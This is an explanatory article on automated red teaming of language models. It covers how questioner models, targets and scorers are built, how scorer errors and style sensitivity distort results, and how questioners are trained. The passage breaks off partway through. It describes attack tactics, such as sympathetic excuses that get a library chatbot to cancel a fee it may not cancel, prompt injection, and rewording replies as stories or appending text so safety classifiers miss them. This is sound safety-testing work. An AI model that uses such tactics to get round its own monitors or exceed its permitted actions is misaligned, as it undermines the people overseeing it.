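# Testing language models with a questioner and a learned scorer: how the loop is built, run and checked

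## What the loop is and what it is used for

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to answer messages and continue passages. Developers can pay people to question such a model to find out where it misbehaves. They can also have a second language model write the questions and another program rate the answers, then use the ratings to guide what the second model writes next. Most researchers class this loop as automated red teaming. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before somebody else does.

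The questioner is the model that writes the questions, the target is the model under test, and the scorer rates the target's replies. Developers use this loop for different purposes. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, built it at DeepMind to find offensive replies, leaked training data and real phone numbers that a chatbot gave out as its own. Google DeepMind (2025) described an automated system that tests its Gemini models against indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads. At the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, use the loop to test the filters around a financial-services model. Perez and colleagues write that developers can respond to a failure by blocking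 certain phrases, deleting the offending passages from the training data, adding an example of good behaviour to the chatbot's instructions, or training the model away from the harmful reply.

### An example over two rounds

Suppose a library runs a help chatbot that must never promise to cancel a late fee, because only staff may do that. The library tests it with a questioner. In the first round, the questioner asks what a reader owes on a book that is two days late, and the chatbot answers that the fee is 40 pence. The scorer, whose scores here run from 0 (rule kept) to 1 (rule broken), returns 0.03, which steers the questioner away from plain questions about amounts. In the second round, the questioner writes as a reader who spent the week in hospital and hopes the library can cancel the fee just this once. The chatbot replies that it has cancelled the fee. The scorer returns 0.94, so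 the next round will contain more questions with a sympathetic excuse.

A real round contains many questions. Liu and colleagues generate twelve attempts at each of four goals, for a total of 48 per round, and their reported runs last 50 rounds.

### What changes between rounds

How a score steers the questioner depends on what the developer allows to change. In the smallest version, only the questions change. Both models keep their weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves, and the questioner adapts by reading earlier replies or receiving new instructions. *Petri* (2025), an open-source tool from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, works this way. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language. An "auditor" model sets up the scenario, talks to the target over several messages, and can roll the conversation back to try another approach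 if the target refuses. A judge model scores the transcripts, and the researcher reads the most interesting ones and revises the instructions.

A questions-only loop can show whether a failure exists. One confirmed reply in which the library's chatbot cancels a fee is enough to show that it does. A thousand clean replies are much less conclusive. According to Perez and colleagues, finding nothing is evidence of low risk on the kind of cases tested. Average scores from such a loop also need careful interpretation. Anthropic ran 111 scenario instructions against 14 models at launch and warned that the overall scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, since many of the instructions aren't designed to elicit the behaviour a given score measures. Comparisons between models on the same instructions are more informative.

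This version nonetheless has the widest documented use in testing finished models. Anthropic has included Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its testing for whether models tend to sabotage AI research. In May 2026, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now comes with more than 170 built-in scenarios.

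In a trained-questioner loop, training changes the questioner's weights while the target stays fixed. If hospital stories score well against the library's chatbot, training makes the questioner more likely to produce similar questions, without anyone having to tell it that they work. In each round, Liu and colleagues generate attempts, score the replies, discard unusable attempts and near-duplicates, train the questioner on the rest, and load the updated questioner for the next round.

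This version also estimates how hard the failure is to find, measured in attempts or rounds of training. The estimate applies only to the questioner and budget used. A failure that takes a small questioner forty rounds to find might take a stronger one a single round, and a questioner that never finds it may have trained badly.

The largest version of the loop also retrains the target. The library would train its chatbot to answer the hospital question with a polite referral to the desk, and the next round would test whether the chatbot still cancels the fee for a reader with a delayed flight. This shows whether training fixed the failure in general or only for the phrasing that exposed it. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) makes the same distinction between training an attacker against a fixed defender and training both together. It also describes an earlier system, Self-RedTeam, in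 which one model with a single set of weights plays both attacker and defender.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) is a current large-scale example. OpenAI trained a questioner alongside a collection of defender models. The questioner earned reward for eliciting a valid failure, such as a successful prompt injection, and the defenders earned reward for resisting the attack while still completing their original task. The task requirement matters because a model that refuses everything would resist attacks but be useless. OpenAI then used the finished questioner to write attacks for the training of GPT‑5.6, and it reports that GPT‑5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections. Because GPT‑Red's attacks were also used in training, this figure is good evidence that the training worked but weaker evidence of resistance to attackers that use other methods.

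### Turns, rounds and kinds of scorer

A turn is one question and one reply within a conversation. A round is one full cycle of asking, scoring and updating a model or its instructions. If a reader asks the library's chatbot about the fee, then mentions the hospital, then asks for a favour, the conversation has three turns. One round may contain hundreds of such conversations.

Authors use "round" and "turn" inconsistently. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) uses "multiple rounds of dialogue" to mean multiple turns. In the "multi-round" method of *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a round is a complete training cycle. "The attack succeeded in round four" could therefore refer to the fourth message in a chat or the fourth generation of a model.

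The scorer can be a learned scorer or a prompted judge. To build a learned scorer, the library would have staff label thousands of replies as keeping or breaking the fee rule, then train a model on those labels. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) did something similar at Anthropic in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They showed people two replies at each turn, asked which was more harmful, and trained a model on the choices. Developers can also use an existing learned scorer, as *MAGIC* (2026) does with the safety classifier Qwen3Guard.

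A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that reads written criteria along with the reply. The library could change its criteria by editing a paragraph, whereas a learned scorer might need new labels. However, the judge may not follow the criteria. Anthropic found that judges occasionally marked a transcript as misaligned even when the written criteria explicitly excluded it. Liu and colleagues also note that a judge hosted elsewhere adds a network call for every attack, which is one reason they tested smaller specialised models as replacements. Some faults require neither a judge nor a learned scorer. For example, a few lines of code can check whether a reply contains a social security number.

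Every scorer makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless reply that the scorer labels unsafe. For example, the chatbot writes "I can't cancel the fee, but the desk can", and the scorer flags it because of the words "cancel the fee". A false negative is an unsafe reply that the scorer labels safe, such as "don't worry about the 40 pence".

In a questions-only loop, someone reading the flagged transcript can discard a false positive in a minute, but in a trained-questioner loop the false positive becomes a reward, and training pushes the questioner to produce more of them. When Liu and colleagues checked early evaluations by hand, they found that the reward could imply more successes than they confirmed. False negatives are harder to notice because few people read replies that have passed. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold at which the scorer calls a reply harmful,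 which catches more harmful replies but also causes more false alarms.

The term "false positive" can also mislead, because *MAGIC* uses it for a target's refusal of a safe request, which is the target's error and not the scorer's.

### Which way the score runs

The library's scorer gave high numbers to bad replies, but many published scorers give them low numbers. Ge and colleagues print an example in which a successful attack gets a safety score of 0.02 and a refusal gets 0.91. On the scale that Perez and colleagues use, 0.91 would mark a reply as almost certainly offensive. Ganguli and colleagues plot scores of both kinds side by side.

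| Work | What the number measures | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Probability that the reply is offensive | Unsafe |
| Ganguli and colleagues | The human questioner's own rating of success, 0 to 4 | Unsafe |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Harmlessness score from a trained model | Safe |
| Ge and colleagues | Safety score from a trained model | Safe |
| Liu and colleagues | Compliance with the policy, 0 to 1 | Safe |
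| Anthropic (Petri) | Most of 36 default dimensions, 0 to 1 | Unsafe, except for "admirable" and "fun or funny" |

The direction of the score can even change within one system. Liu and colleagues count a reply with a compliance score below 0.25 as breaking the policy, then reward the questioner with one minus that score, so a low score for the reply gives the questioner a high reward. Anyone who reports a score from such a loop has to state its direction each time, because a reader told only that "the mean score rose to 0.8" cannot tell whether the model got better.

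### From human questioners to retrained targets

At first, people wrote the adversarial messages. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to write messages that they themselves considered offensive but that an offensive-language detector would mark as safe. The researchers retrained the detector on these messages, had the workers try to fool the new version, and repeated the cycle for three rounds of 1,000 messages each. The target was the detector, and no chatbot replied to the messages.

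The workers adapted by using less profanity and, by the third round, more negation. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of messages written with no detector to beat, 2.6% of those from the first adversarial round and 1.2% of those from the third. Training on the adversarial messages improved detection. On the adversarial test messages from all rounds, the final detector reached an F1 score of 67.6 out of 100, compared with 41.8 for a detector trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages. F1 combines the share of a detector's alarms that are right with the share of offensive messages it catches.

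In 2022, DeepMind replaced the human questioner with a language model, arguing that the expense of hand-written tests limits their number and variety. It did not change the target model's weights. The scorer still depended on human work, because it was trained on conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke chatbots.

People continued to write attacks by hand after the DeepMind paper. Ganguli and colleagues, who cite it, collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers, in conversations that mostly ran from one to four turns. About 80% of the attacks came from roughly 50 workers, so even a large human effort can depend heavily on the habits of a few people. In 2023, Ge and colleagues at Meta went further and retrained both the target and the questioner in every round.

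### A setup without a settled name

The loop and its parts have no standard names. "Automated red teaming", "automated auditing", "self-play" and "attacker-defender co-training" all refer to some version of the loop, and a literature search for one term will miss work that uses the others. Researchers call the questioner a red-team model, attacker, adversarial model or auditor. Some call it a coach, but in 2026 that word mostly appears in research on training models to reason, which has a different aim.

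In *CPMöbius* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, a coach model sets mathematics problems for a player model. The player answers each problem several times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. The coach keeps a problem only if between 20% and 80% of the answers match that answer, which removes problems that look too easy or too hard. The player then trains on the remaining problems, and the researchers measure how its accuracy on a fixed set of test problems has changed.

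For each problem, the coach's reward is the share of the player's answers that matched the majority, multiplied by that change in accuracy. If 60% of the answers to a problem agreed and the player's accuracy then rose by two percentage points, the reward would be 0.6 times 0.02, or 0.012. If accuracy fell by two points instead, the reward would be minus 0.012. The coach therefore earns a positive reward only when the player improves, whereas the questioner in a safety loop is rewarded when the target fails. CPMöbius also uses a majority vote among the player's own answers instead of a learned scorer. Its results concern reasoning rather than safety, and include an average accuracy gain of 4.9 points for one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model.

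## Building the scorer and testing it before use

Developers build and test the scorer first, because a scorer that rewards the wrong replies teaches the questioner to find the wrong failures. They define the behaviour it should detect, collect labelled replies, train a model on the labels (or write criteria for a prompted judge), choose a threshold, and test the result on replies like those the loop will produce. The test deserves the most effort, because a scorer that closely matches people's labels on one set of replies can do little better than guessing on another.

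### Defining the behaviour

Some real replies are hard to label under the library's rule against promising to cancel late fees. For example, "I'm sure the desk will cancel it" and "consider it sorted" might both count as promises. The library needs to put in writing how to label such cases, because labellers who decide them differently give the scorer contradictory examples.

Research teams also set different thresholds for counting a reply as unsafe. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for failures in a target and in its reward model at the same time. Its judge rates each reply from 0, a firm refusal, to 5, and the team counts any reply above 0 as unsafe, even a vague one that gives away nothing useful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a March preprint, uses a scale from 1 to 5 and counts replies as harmful from level 3 upwards. The same vague reply could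 count as harmless on this scale, because level 2 covers replies that seem to engage with the request but redirect it or leave out the substance. Labellers on that project also rated whether a reply complied with the request, even if its instructions would fail in practice.

A prompted judge's criteria are easy to edit, but there is little good evidence that judges follow the edits. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they could learn from new information but rarely changed a verdict when the context or the definition of safety differed from their built-in notion of it. This is a particular risk for a rule like the library's, since most people would see nothing unsafe about cancelling a 40 pence fee. A sensible check is to write a few dozen replies on which the library's rule and ordinary ideas of harm disagree,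 and see whether the verdicts follow the rule.

### Collecting labels and training on them

Human labellers often disagree, so Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, had three annotators compare each of 2,303 pairs of replies and took the majority view. They also point out a problem that careful labelling cannot fix. If 80% of the safe replies in a dataset contain an apology, a scorer that has only learned to spot apologies will agree with the human labels most of the time, and a test on the same dataset won't reveal that it has learned nothing else.

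DeepMind's 2022 scorer had a fault of this kind. Perez and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher, the model family their target also came from, on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a dataset of the crowdworkers' conversations with chatbots. The classifier took the conversation so far as input, along with the latest message, because classifiers that ignored the history had been inaccurate. It classified 84.5% of the dataset's own examples correctly, with an F1 score of 87.5.

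The team then used the classifier to rate the questioner's questions, and it flagged 3.5 times as many questions as replies. In the training conversations, the human provocateur always spoke first, so odd-numbered messages were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive, and the classifier had learned to use a message's position as evidence of offensiveness. Adding "Hello" before each question made the question the second message and cut the share of flagged questions by a factor of 3.5. The test conversations had the same speaker order, so the accuracy figure could not have revealed the fault.

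This kind of classifier outputs a probability *p* that a reply is unsafe. For a reply labelled unsafe, the usual training penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. Training lowers the total penalty over all the labelled replies.

A reward model learns from pairs of replies in which the labeller, or another model, has marked the better one. The penalty for each pair is −log σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where *r*₁ is the model's score for the better reply, *r*₂ is its score for the worse one, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*). The penalty is about 0.05 if the better reply scores three points higher and about 3.05 if it scores three points lower. Because the penalty depends only on the difference, adding ten points to every score would not change it, and no particular score means "unsafe". Liang and colleagues, for example, divide their reward model's scores by 40 before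 using them to choose new attacks.

A language model can write the comparisons in place of people. In ARES, the language model writes a harmful and a safe reply to each attack, and the pair becomes a training example. Fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter reward model took only two and a half hours on eight graphics processors. However, the scorer learns any errors the language model makes in applying the policy.

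### Comparing four kinds of scorer

| Scorer | Cost | Range | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Minutes to write, almost nothing to run | Faults with a recognisable form, such as a phone number | Misses paraphrases and flags harmless text of the same form |
| Trained classifier | Often thousands of labels, then cheap to run | The behaviour that its labels cover | Relies on accidental patterns in the labels |
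| Reward model | Many compared pairs, then cheap to run | Grades replies from better to worse | Has no natural cut-off and may prefer one unsafe reply to another |
| Prompted judge | Written criteria, then a call to a large model for every reply | Almost anything that people can describe | Keeps to its own idea of harm and reacts to tone |

*RADAR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared two fixed rules, five trained classifiers and six prompted judges on four labelled datasets. On the paper's own set of 800 difficult replies, Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and a prompted 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 were each right 90% of the time, and GPT-5 was right 87% of the time. A rule that looks only at how a reply begins was right 56% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 87% on replies by Llama 3.1 to 5.5% on replies by Grok-3, so testing it only on Llama's replies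 would have made it look far more reliable than it was.

No type of scorer did well everywhere. On two public datasets where the harm is implicit or depends on context, the six prompted judges scored between 46% and 57%, and Llama Guard 3 fell to 46% and 36%. ShieldLM, a classifier, was the best single scorer on both, at 56% and 61%.

The same team argues that judges go easy on replies from their own model family. When each of four models rated its own replies, it missed at least 11.4% more unsafe ones than the team's panel of judges did. Some of that gap may arise because a panel misses fewer unsafe replies than a single judge, whoever wrote them. The accuracy figures are also mixed. GPT-5 was least accurate on its own replies (76%, against 89% or more on the others), but Llama 3.1 was most accurate on its own, at 96.5%. Using a judge from another family takes little extra effort and seems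 a reasonable precaution.

### Choosing a threshold

Perez and colleagues counted a reply as offensive if its probability was 0.5 or higher. This is the common default, but a classifier score of 0.5 doesn't guarantee that a reply has a 50% chance of being unsafe. Developers can choose a better threshold by setting aside some labelled replies, measuring the recall and false-positive rate at each candidate threshold, and deciding how much each kind of mistake matters to them. They then need a separate labelled set for the final test, because the chosen threshold will perform slightly better on the replies used to select it than on new ones.

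Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a scorer separates safe from unsafe replies across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the scorer rates a randomly chosen unsafe reply as more unsafe than a randomly chosen safe one. A perfect scorer has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5. DeepMind's classifier reached 0.924 on its own dataset.

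### Why precision falls as the target improves

Suppose the library's chatbot gives 10,000 replies and 2% of them break the rule. The scorer catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 3% of the other replies. Most of its flags are wrong, because replies that follow the rule outnumber violations by 49 to 1. The library then retrains the chatbot until only 0.5% of its replies break the rule, and scores another 10,000.

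| | 2% unsafe | 0.5% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies | 200 | 50 |
| Caught by the scorer | 180 | 45 |
| Harmless replies wrongly flagged | 294 | about 299 |
| All flagged replies | 474 | about 344 |
| Precision | 38% | 13% |
| Reported unsafe rate | 4.7% | 3.4% |

The real rate has fallen by three-quarters, and the reported rate by little more than a quarter. Even a perfect chatbot would get a reported rate of 3%. If *p* is the share of unsafe replies, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

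precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

As *p* shrinks, the second term comes to make up most of the denominator. To keep precision at 38% after the retraining, the library would have to cut the false-positive rate from 3% to about 0.7%.

Raising the threshold can reduce false flags. Suppose that, at a higher threshold, the scorer catches 75% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless replies. If 2% of 10,000 replies are unsafe, it flags 199, of which 150 are real. Precision doubles to 75%, but the scorer misses 30 more violations. A library whose staff read every flag might prefer the lower threshold. If the flags are used directly to train a questioner, the higher one is probably better.

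In DeepMind's first experiment, the questioner, before any training, asked half a million questions, and the classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%. If it had wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless replies, more than half of those flags would have been false alarms. The classifier's test result is little help in working out how many were. It got 15.5% of the test examples wrong, but it cannot have wrongly flagged anything like that share of the chatbot's replies, because it flagged only 3.7% of them in total.

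### Checking flagged replies by hand

*A Coin Flip for Safety* is the most extensive check of this problem on replies to attacks. The researchers put 100 of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test set, to four open-weight targets: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen3-32B. They used five attack methods, ranging from repeating the plain request to Best-of-N, which sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of it. The StrongREJECT scorer rated every reply from 0 to 1, and people labelled only replies scored above 0.5.

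The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and paid an outside service to label 4,272 more. The outside labellers first had to pass a ten-question quiz. The researchers reviewed 90 of the outside labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the reply was harmful. The two batches add up to 6,642, the total in the abstract, although the paper gives 6,442 in one place.

A more serious slip is in the labelling results. The paper reports 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but those counts give 21.6% and 78.4%. The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped, because the paper also notes that replies become rarer as the harm level rises. If so, only about one in five of the labelled StrongREJECT flags was correct.

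The researchers next tested whether four other published scorers (Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the classifier that comes with HarmBench) could tell the real failures from the false alarms. They used 2,746 replies, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of target and attack, so guessing would score 50%. Average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a figure caption.

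Accuracy depended on the combination of target and attack. For plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of the replies from Llama-3.1-8B and up to 58% of those from the larger Gemma. Replies from the smaller targets were slightly harder to judge overall. A different threshold would not have helped much, because AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds, was also low. On Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for one attack, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.64 for another.

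These errors change which attack looks strongest. An attack usually counts as successful on a test goal if the scorer flags at least one reply, so an attack that makes thousands of attempts has thousands of chances to trigger a false alarm. To correct for this, the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the scorer's precision on that attack's replies. In the case they highlight, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

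The correction is rough because precision is measured on single replies, while the success rate counts goals. A goal with several flagged replies is more likely to contain a real failure than a goal with one. If each flag had an independent 22% chance of being right, five flags on the same goal would give a 71% chance of at least one real failure, so the researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies per goal. The true gain is probably smaller, since flags on the same goal will often share a cause. Multiplying by precision also doesn't account for unsafe replies that the scorer passed. In the library example, 4.7% times 38% gives 1.8%, slightly below the true 2%, because the scorer missed a tenth of the violations.

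The study's main limit is how it selected replies. Nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT did not flag, so the number of unsafe ones among them is unknown. The study also gives little evidence of how accurate the other four scorers would be on all replies, most of which were refusals or irrelevant answers that would be easy to score. The researchers chose this design because labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up their budget. A proper estimate of missed failures would require labelling a sample of the unflagged replies.

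### Why other checks find high agreement

Scorers look much better in other human checks. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four trained scorers on 100 human-labelled replies, half of them unsafe. Llama Guard 3 was right on 92% and the HarmBench classifier on 83%, although both belong to the group that averaged under 60% in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

Liang and colleagues checked the prompted judge in ARES on 100 attacks and replies drawn at random from their search for failures. Three security researchers labelled each reply as safe or unsafe. They agreed with the judge on every reply it had labelled safe and 96% of those it had labelled unsafe. DeepSeek-V3.2, a second judge from a different developer, agreed with the first on 98% of the replies labelled safe and 97% of those labelled unsafe.

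The base rate accounts for part of the gap. In ARES, 63.5% of the attempts exposed a failure in the target, its reward model or both, so unsafe replies were probably common in the sample. If 60 of 100 replies were unsafe, the library's scorer would flag 54 of them plus about one harmless reply, for a precision of 98%. With the same error rates, its precision was 38% when 2% of replies were unsafe.

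Base rates cannot explain the near-chance accuracy in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, because the researchers balanced their test set. The more likely cause is that they selected flagged replies. Suppose that one scorer wrongly flags 294 of the library's 9,800 harmless replies because they contain the words "cancel the fee". A second scorer reacts to the same words and wrongly flags 250 of those 294 replies and no others. Its false-positive rate is 2.6% on all the harmless replies but 85% on the ones the first scorer wrongly flagged. Testing the second scorer only on flagged replies would therefore make it look much less accurate than testing it on randomly chosen ones.

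The two definitions also matter. ARES counts any departure from a firm refusal as unsafe, so its annotators mostly had to decide whether a reply was a refusal, which is easier than deciding how much help it gave. The ARES sample was also small. If the judge had called about 37 of the 100 replies safe, finding no errors among them would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 8% for such replies.

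Both results have some merit, and which is more relevant depends on the loop. A trained questioner learns from flagged replies, so its developers should worry about precision on those, which is closer to what *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured. Either way, agreement figures from another target are a poor substitute for labelling a few hundred replies from one's own. The number of unsafe replies in that sample matters more than its total size. If a scorer catches 45 of 50 unsafe replies, its true recall could plausibly be from 79% to 96%, and at a 2% unsafe rate the library would need to label about 2,500 randomly chosen replies to find those 50.

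### Sensitivity to tone and style

A questioner changes the style of the replies it gets, for instance by asking for a story, so developers need to know whether style alone changes the score. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite their 100 labelled replies as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. People who hadn't seen the original labels gave the new versions the same labels in 99% to 100% of cases, so the rewriting had barely changed how harmful the replies were.

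The scorers were less consistent. When replies were in story form, the false-negative rate rose from 12% to 36% for the HarmBench classifier, from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma, Google's safety classifier, and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 instead flagged more harmless replies as harmful, 18% rather than 12%. Bullet points made every scorer slightly more accurate. The set had only 50 unsafe replies, so the largest change amounts to twelve replies and the exact sizes are uncertain, but the false-negative rate rose for three of the four scorers.

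The team also added text to unsafe replies to mislead the scorer, leaving the harmful content in place. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four on ordinary replies, judged every altered reply safe.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested prompted judges that compare two replies for safety. They paired each reply with a copy that opened with an apology, so the right answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy almost every time. Most of the other ten judges also tended to choose it, but Command R clearly favored the original and Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

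In a more realistic test, the judges compared replies from two models, and the researchers added the apology to one model's replies. This changed that model's win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points for five of the judges. The order of the two replies could matter more, with a shift of up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku. Rewording a reply to make it longer had almost no effect.

These judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current models, but two of the findings are still useful. Larger judges were not consistently steadier than smaller ones, and judges that agreed more often with people were not necessarily less sensitive to such surface features. So a developer has to test separately whether style affects the verdicts. The library could take a hundred labelled replies, add an apology to each or recast it as a story, and count how many verdicts change.

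### Panels of judges

Taking a majority vote among several scorers should reduce errors if the scorers make different mistakes. If three scorers each wrongly flag 3% of harmless replies and catch 90% of violations, and their errors are independent, the majority will wrongly flag only about 0.26% of harmless replies and catch 97% of violations. In the library example, where 2% of replies are violations, precision would rise from 38% to 88%. If all three scorers make the same mistakes, the vote changes nothing.

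The evidence suggests that scorers share many mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measures agreement among scorers as 1 − *H*(*q*), where *q* is the share that label a reply harmful and the entropy *H* measures how divided the vote is. For four scorers, a unanimous vote gives 1, a three-to-one split gives 0.19 and a tie gives 0. On several of the 100 requests, the scorers were almost unanimous but disagreed with the human labels. Scorers also did much worse than usual on replies that all the others had got wrong. Accuracy on these replies was between 17% and 30% for three scorers whose overall accuracy was between 51% and 59%.

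The same researchers propose a test set of the 41 requests on which the scorers were most accurate. Average accuracy rises to 70% on this set, partly because the requests were chosen for high accuracy, so scorers would probably be less accurate on new replies to them. A test limited to easily judged requests could also leave out important harms.

Chen and colleagues report better results from a panel of models that debate. In RADAR, one model checks a reply against explicit rules, another looks for hidden risks, and a third criticises both. After up to three rounds, a fourth gives the verdict. RADAR reached 97.4% on the team's difficult replies. A plain vote among the same four models reached 91.8%. Open debate without assigned roles, followed by a vote, reached 92.6%, a gain over plain voting of about six replies in 800. Assigning roles therefore seems to matter more than debate alone. RADAR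 needs up to ten model calls per reply, or up to 100,000 for the library's 10,000 replies. A developer could use the panel only for flagged replies and a classifier that needs less compute for the rest.

Agreement within a panel is easy to misread. Khandelwal (2026), in *AdversaBench*, used three judges and a fourth model as tiebreaker to confirm failures by a deliberately weak target on reasoning, tool use and instruction-following. The failures were mistakes at these tasks and did not involve harmful content. Pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was nevertheless between −0.05 and −0.11. It is defined as

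κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ the agreement expected if each judge voted at random at its own usual rate. One judge called 97% of replies failures and another 90%, so they would agree 87% of the time by chance, and they did agree 87% of the time. A panel in a loop can produce the same effect in reverse when nearly every reply is safe.

The study is small and has no independent human labels. Khandelwal gives the number of starting prompts as 45, but the agreement figures match the 30 prompts used in an earlier pilot. The judges were not independent of the questioner, because the strictest judge, Llama 3.3 70B, was also the main model writing the attacks, and the tiebreaker wrote the harder ones.

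Its most useful result is where the judges disagreed. They never disagreed on reasoning failures, but they did on a third of the instruction-following ones. In one of these, the target had to summarise a text in exactly three sentences and also explain it in detail. It wrote several paragraphs, which two judges failed and one passed. A fourth vote can settle the recorded verdict in such a case, but the disagreement comes from the instruction's conflicting demands. When the library's judges disagree over "I'm sure the desk will cancel it", its staff should read the reply and make the written rule clearer.

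## Training the questioner

Once the scorer works, developers list what the questioner should try to make the target do, choose how to use the scores to improve its questions, and check that the questions stay varied as they become more successful. Keeping them varied has proved the hardest part, because training that raises the success rate tends to make the questions more alike.

### Listing the goals

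A developer could skip the list and reward the questioner whenever a general safety classifier flags a reply. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, warn that such a questioner may elicit only profanity, even if the classifier can recognise many other faults. The overall success rate would look high and hide the fact that the other faults had gone untested. Reporting success separately for each goal would make this visible.

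Each goal also needs its own success criterion. Suppose the library's questioner is trying to get a late fee cancelled, and the chatbot reveals what another reader has borrowed. That is a real fault, but if the scorer credits it to the fee goal, training will produce more questions about other people's loans when the library wanted to test its fee rule. Liu and colleagues store a criterion with every goal and tell the scorer to give no credit for an unrelated failure, although their audit found that it sometimes did so anyway. The library's list might begin like this:

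| Goal | Counts as success | Does not count | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel a late fee | The reply says that the fee is gone or will go | The reply sends the reader to the desk | Training |
| Reveal another reader's loans | The reply gives a title or due date from someone else's record | The reply explains the privacy rule | Training |
| Invent opening hours | The reply gives a time that is not in the timetable | The reply says that it doesn't know | Held out |

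Perez and colleagues could use exact criteria when they searched for contact details. They changed a phrase in the questioner's instructions to switch from phone numbers to email addresses, home addresses or social security numbers, and wrote a separate text pattern to detect each. A single success rate for "contact details" would have hidden the differences between types. Of 100,000 replies to questions about phone numbers, 3,206 contained a phone number. The email questions drew 11,683 replies with an email address, and the home address questions drew one reply with a home address, which the chatbot seemed to have made up.

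The wording of a goal affects how hard it is to achieve. Liu and colleagues grade their goals by how much guidance they contain, and give the questioner vaguer ones as it achieves more of them. The library's questioner might start with "get a fee cancelled by describing an illness" and later receive only "get a fee cancelled".

Writing hundreds of goals by hand is slow, so some developers have a language model do it. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes generating instructions and criteria in pairs. The instruction goes into the questioner's prompt and the criteria determine the questioner's reward, so each goal has its own scorer.

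### Keeping some goals out of training

A questioner that does well on the fee goal after weeks of training may have become good at finding faults in chatbots, or it may only have learned that hospital stories get fees cancelled. Developers can tell which by testing it on goals it has never been rewarded for.

How much this test can show depends on how different the held-out goals are from the training goals. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, divides 520 harmful requests from a public collection into 286 for training, 26 for checks during development and 208 for a final test, which Tava never ran. A split like this tests the questioner on new requests of a familiar kind. Padmakumar and colleagues hold out whole kinds of behaviour, training on fifteen goals that mostly concern insults, threats and other abusive content, and testing on six that concern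 computer code and control characters. This test is harder and closer to the situation of a developer who hears about a new kind of fault after training the questioner.

Developers usually save many versions of the questioner and keep the one that does best on a development set of goals. Its score on that set will be partly luck, so they need to use different goals to get the score they report.

### Four ways to get questions

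In 2022, Perez and colleagues compared four ways of producing questions, each optimised more strongly for success than the one before. The target was a chatbot based on the 280-billion-parameter Gopher model, and the questioner in the main experiments was the same model with different instructions.

Plain sampling uses the questioner without training it. The team gave it the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, with no mention of offensive language. They kept what it wrote up to the first question mark and repeated this until they had 500,000 different questions.

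The second method adds earlier questions to the questioner's instructions as examples, favouring the successful ones, and leaves the questioner's weights unchanged. The team used five examples and drew each with a probability proportional to e^(*r*/*T*), where *r* is the scorer's probability that the reply was offensive and *T* was 0.1. A question whose reply scored 0.9 was therefore e⁸, or about 3,000, times as likely to be drawn as one whose reply scored 0.1.

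Supervised training changes the questioner's weights. The team took the 18,444 questions from plain sampling that had drawn an offensive reply. They trained the questioner on 90% of them to make similar questions more likely, and used the rest to check the training. They went through the data only once so that the questioner would keep producing varied questions.

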